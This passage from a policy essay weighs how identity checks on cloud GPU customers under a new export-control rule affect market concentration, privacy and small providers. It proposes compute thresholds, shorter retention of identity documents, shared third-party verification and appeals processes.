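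Neither authority blamed identity checks, so their inquiries don't show that compliance costs concentrate the market. The CMA pointed to the huge investment needed to build data centres, fees for moving data to a competitor, technical incompatibilities and Microsoft's software licences. The inquiries also show that a small provider that fails may be hard to replace, and that customers who dislike how a large provider treats them rarely leave.

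More direct evidence comes from *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), which tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small ones, which raised market concentration by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A rule can therefore favour large companies because customers consider them safer, and enforcement can make that effect last.

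The November rule also favours American providers of any size by exempting them from the new country licences. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, SemiAnalysis predicted a similar effect from the Biden administration's now-abandoned rule, with many chips moving to the largest American cloud companies and little fall in total shipments. It expected the biggest neoclouds to be fine, because they could expand in favoured countries and get licences elsewhere, and thought small regional companies had the most to lose.

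Many neoclouds are already financially weak. In October 2026 The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* described investors' worries about how much neoclouds were borrowing. If a shakeout comes, it will be hard to tell which companies failed because of the rule and which had taken on too much debt. Either way, students and start-ups would have fewer places to rent a GPU.

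In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to impose stricter competition rules on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will also ban fees for switching cloud providers. Both could reduce the harm to customers wrongly refused service because of oversight, by making it easier for them to use another provider.

### Thresholds and shorter retention

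A threshold protects the most people with the fewest drawbacks. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the November threshold. Exempting accounts of this size from ownership checks would spare most students and many small firms, and a hundred such accounts together would only just exceed the threshold. Since someone could open a hundred accounts, the provider would have to watch for ones that share a payment card or start jobs at the same time. Small-scale fraudsters would be exempt too, so the provider would still need spending alerts and a working complaints desk.

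Providers can also keep less information. The 2024 proposal would have required them to keep identity records for two years after an account closed. A provider that checked 10,000 new customers a year, each of whom stayed for a year, would hold files on about 30,000 people at any time. If it deleted document images after 30 days and kept only the name, document type and date of the check, a breach would expose about 800 images.

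Once a provider deleted the images, investigators could no longer re-examine a passport that turned out to be forged, or use the photograph to identify whoever had used it. A provider could reduce this loss by keeping images longer for very large customers, who are fewer and more important to investigators. US export rules would also limit how much a provider could delete, because they generally require companies to keep records of exports for five years.

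### Checks by third parties

A customer who rents from three providers shouldn't need to send a passport to each. A specialist company could check it once and confirm the result to all three. By the end of 2026, EU countries are due to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet, an app that can prove one fact about its owner without revealing the rest. A German programmer could use it to prove her nationality to a neocloud while keeping her address and date of birth private.

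A similar tool for companies is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks use to recognise the same company in different countries. Its public register can include the company's ultimate parent. If cloud providers used the register, 200 neoclouds wouldn't have to investigate the same customer separately, which would help the small ones most. It would settle many easy cases but miss some difficult ones, because it uses accounting rules to define a parent and companies can decline to name one for certain reasons.

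Relying on third parties also moves the risk of a leak to them. Discord users' documents leaked through a contractor, and a company that checked identities for hundreds of clouds would be an even more attractive target. A wallet on the customer's phone avoids much of this risk because no one needs to store passport images centrally.

### Appeals

Identity checks will sometimes be wrong, so customers need a quick way to appeal. A useful appeals process would include a reason for the decision, a person who can reverse it and a deadline. If a provider suspends the machines that run a small firm's website, a correction after three weeks may be too late. During the appeal, the provider could let the firm copy its data, or keep its existing service running while refusing to rent it new machines.

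European law already gives customers some rights to an explanation or a review. The Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to explain why they have suspended an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms, though only online platforms have to run an internal complaints system. The GDPR lets people ask for a human review of some fully automated decisions. Neither law helps much if a provider refuses a customer because its chip supplier told it to.

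Telling customers the reasons for a decision can also help criminals. US banks must not tell customers about suspicious activity reports filed on them, because those customers could destroy evidence or move the money. A cloud provider could keep such reports secret and still explain why an ordinary identity check failed, such as a blurred photograph or a name that matches someone on a blacklist.

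Appeals cost little compared with the business at stake. If a provider wrongly blocked 1% of 100,000 small customers, and each appeal took an hour of staff time at $100, correcting all 1,000 errors would cost $100,000, or $1 for each of the 100,000 customers. A provider may still choose not to hear appeals if it isn't required to, especially when each one costs $100 and the blocked customer spends only $55.
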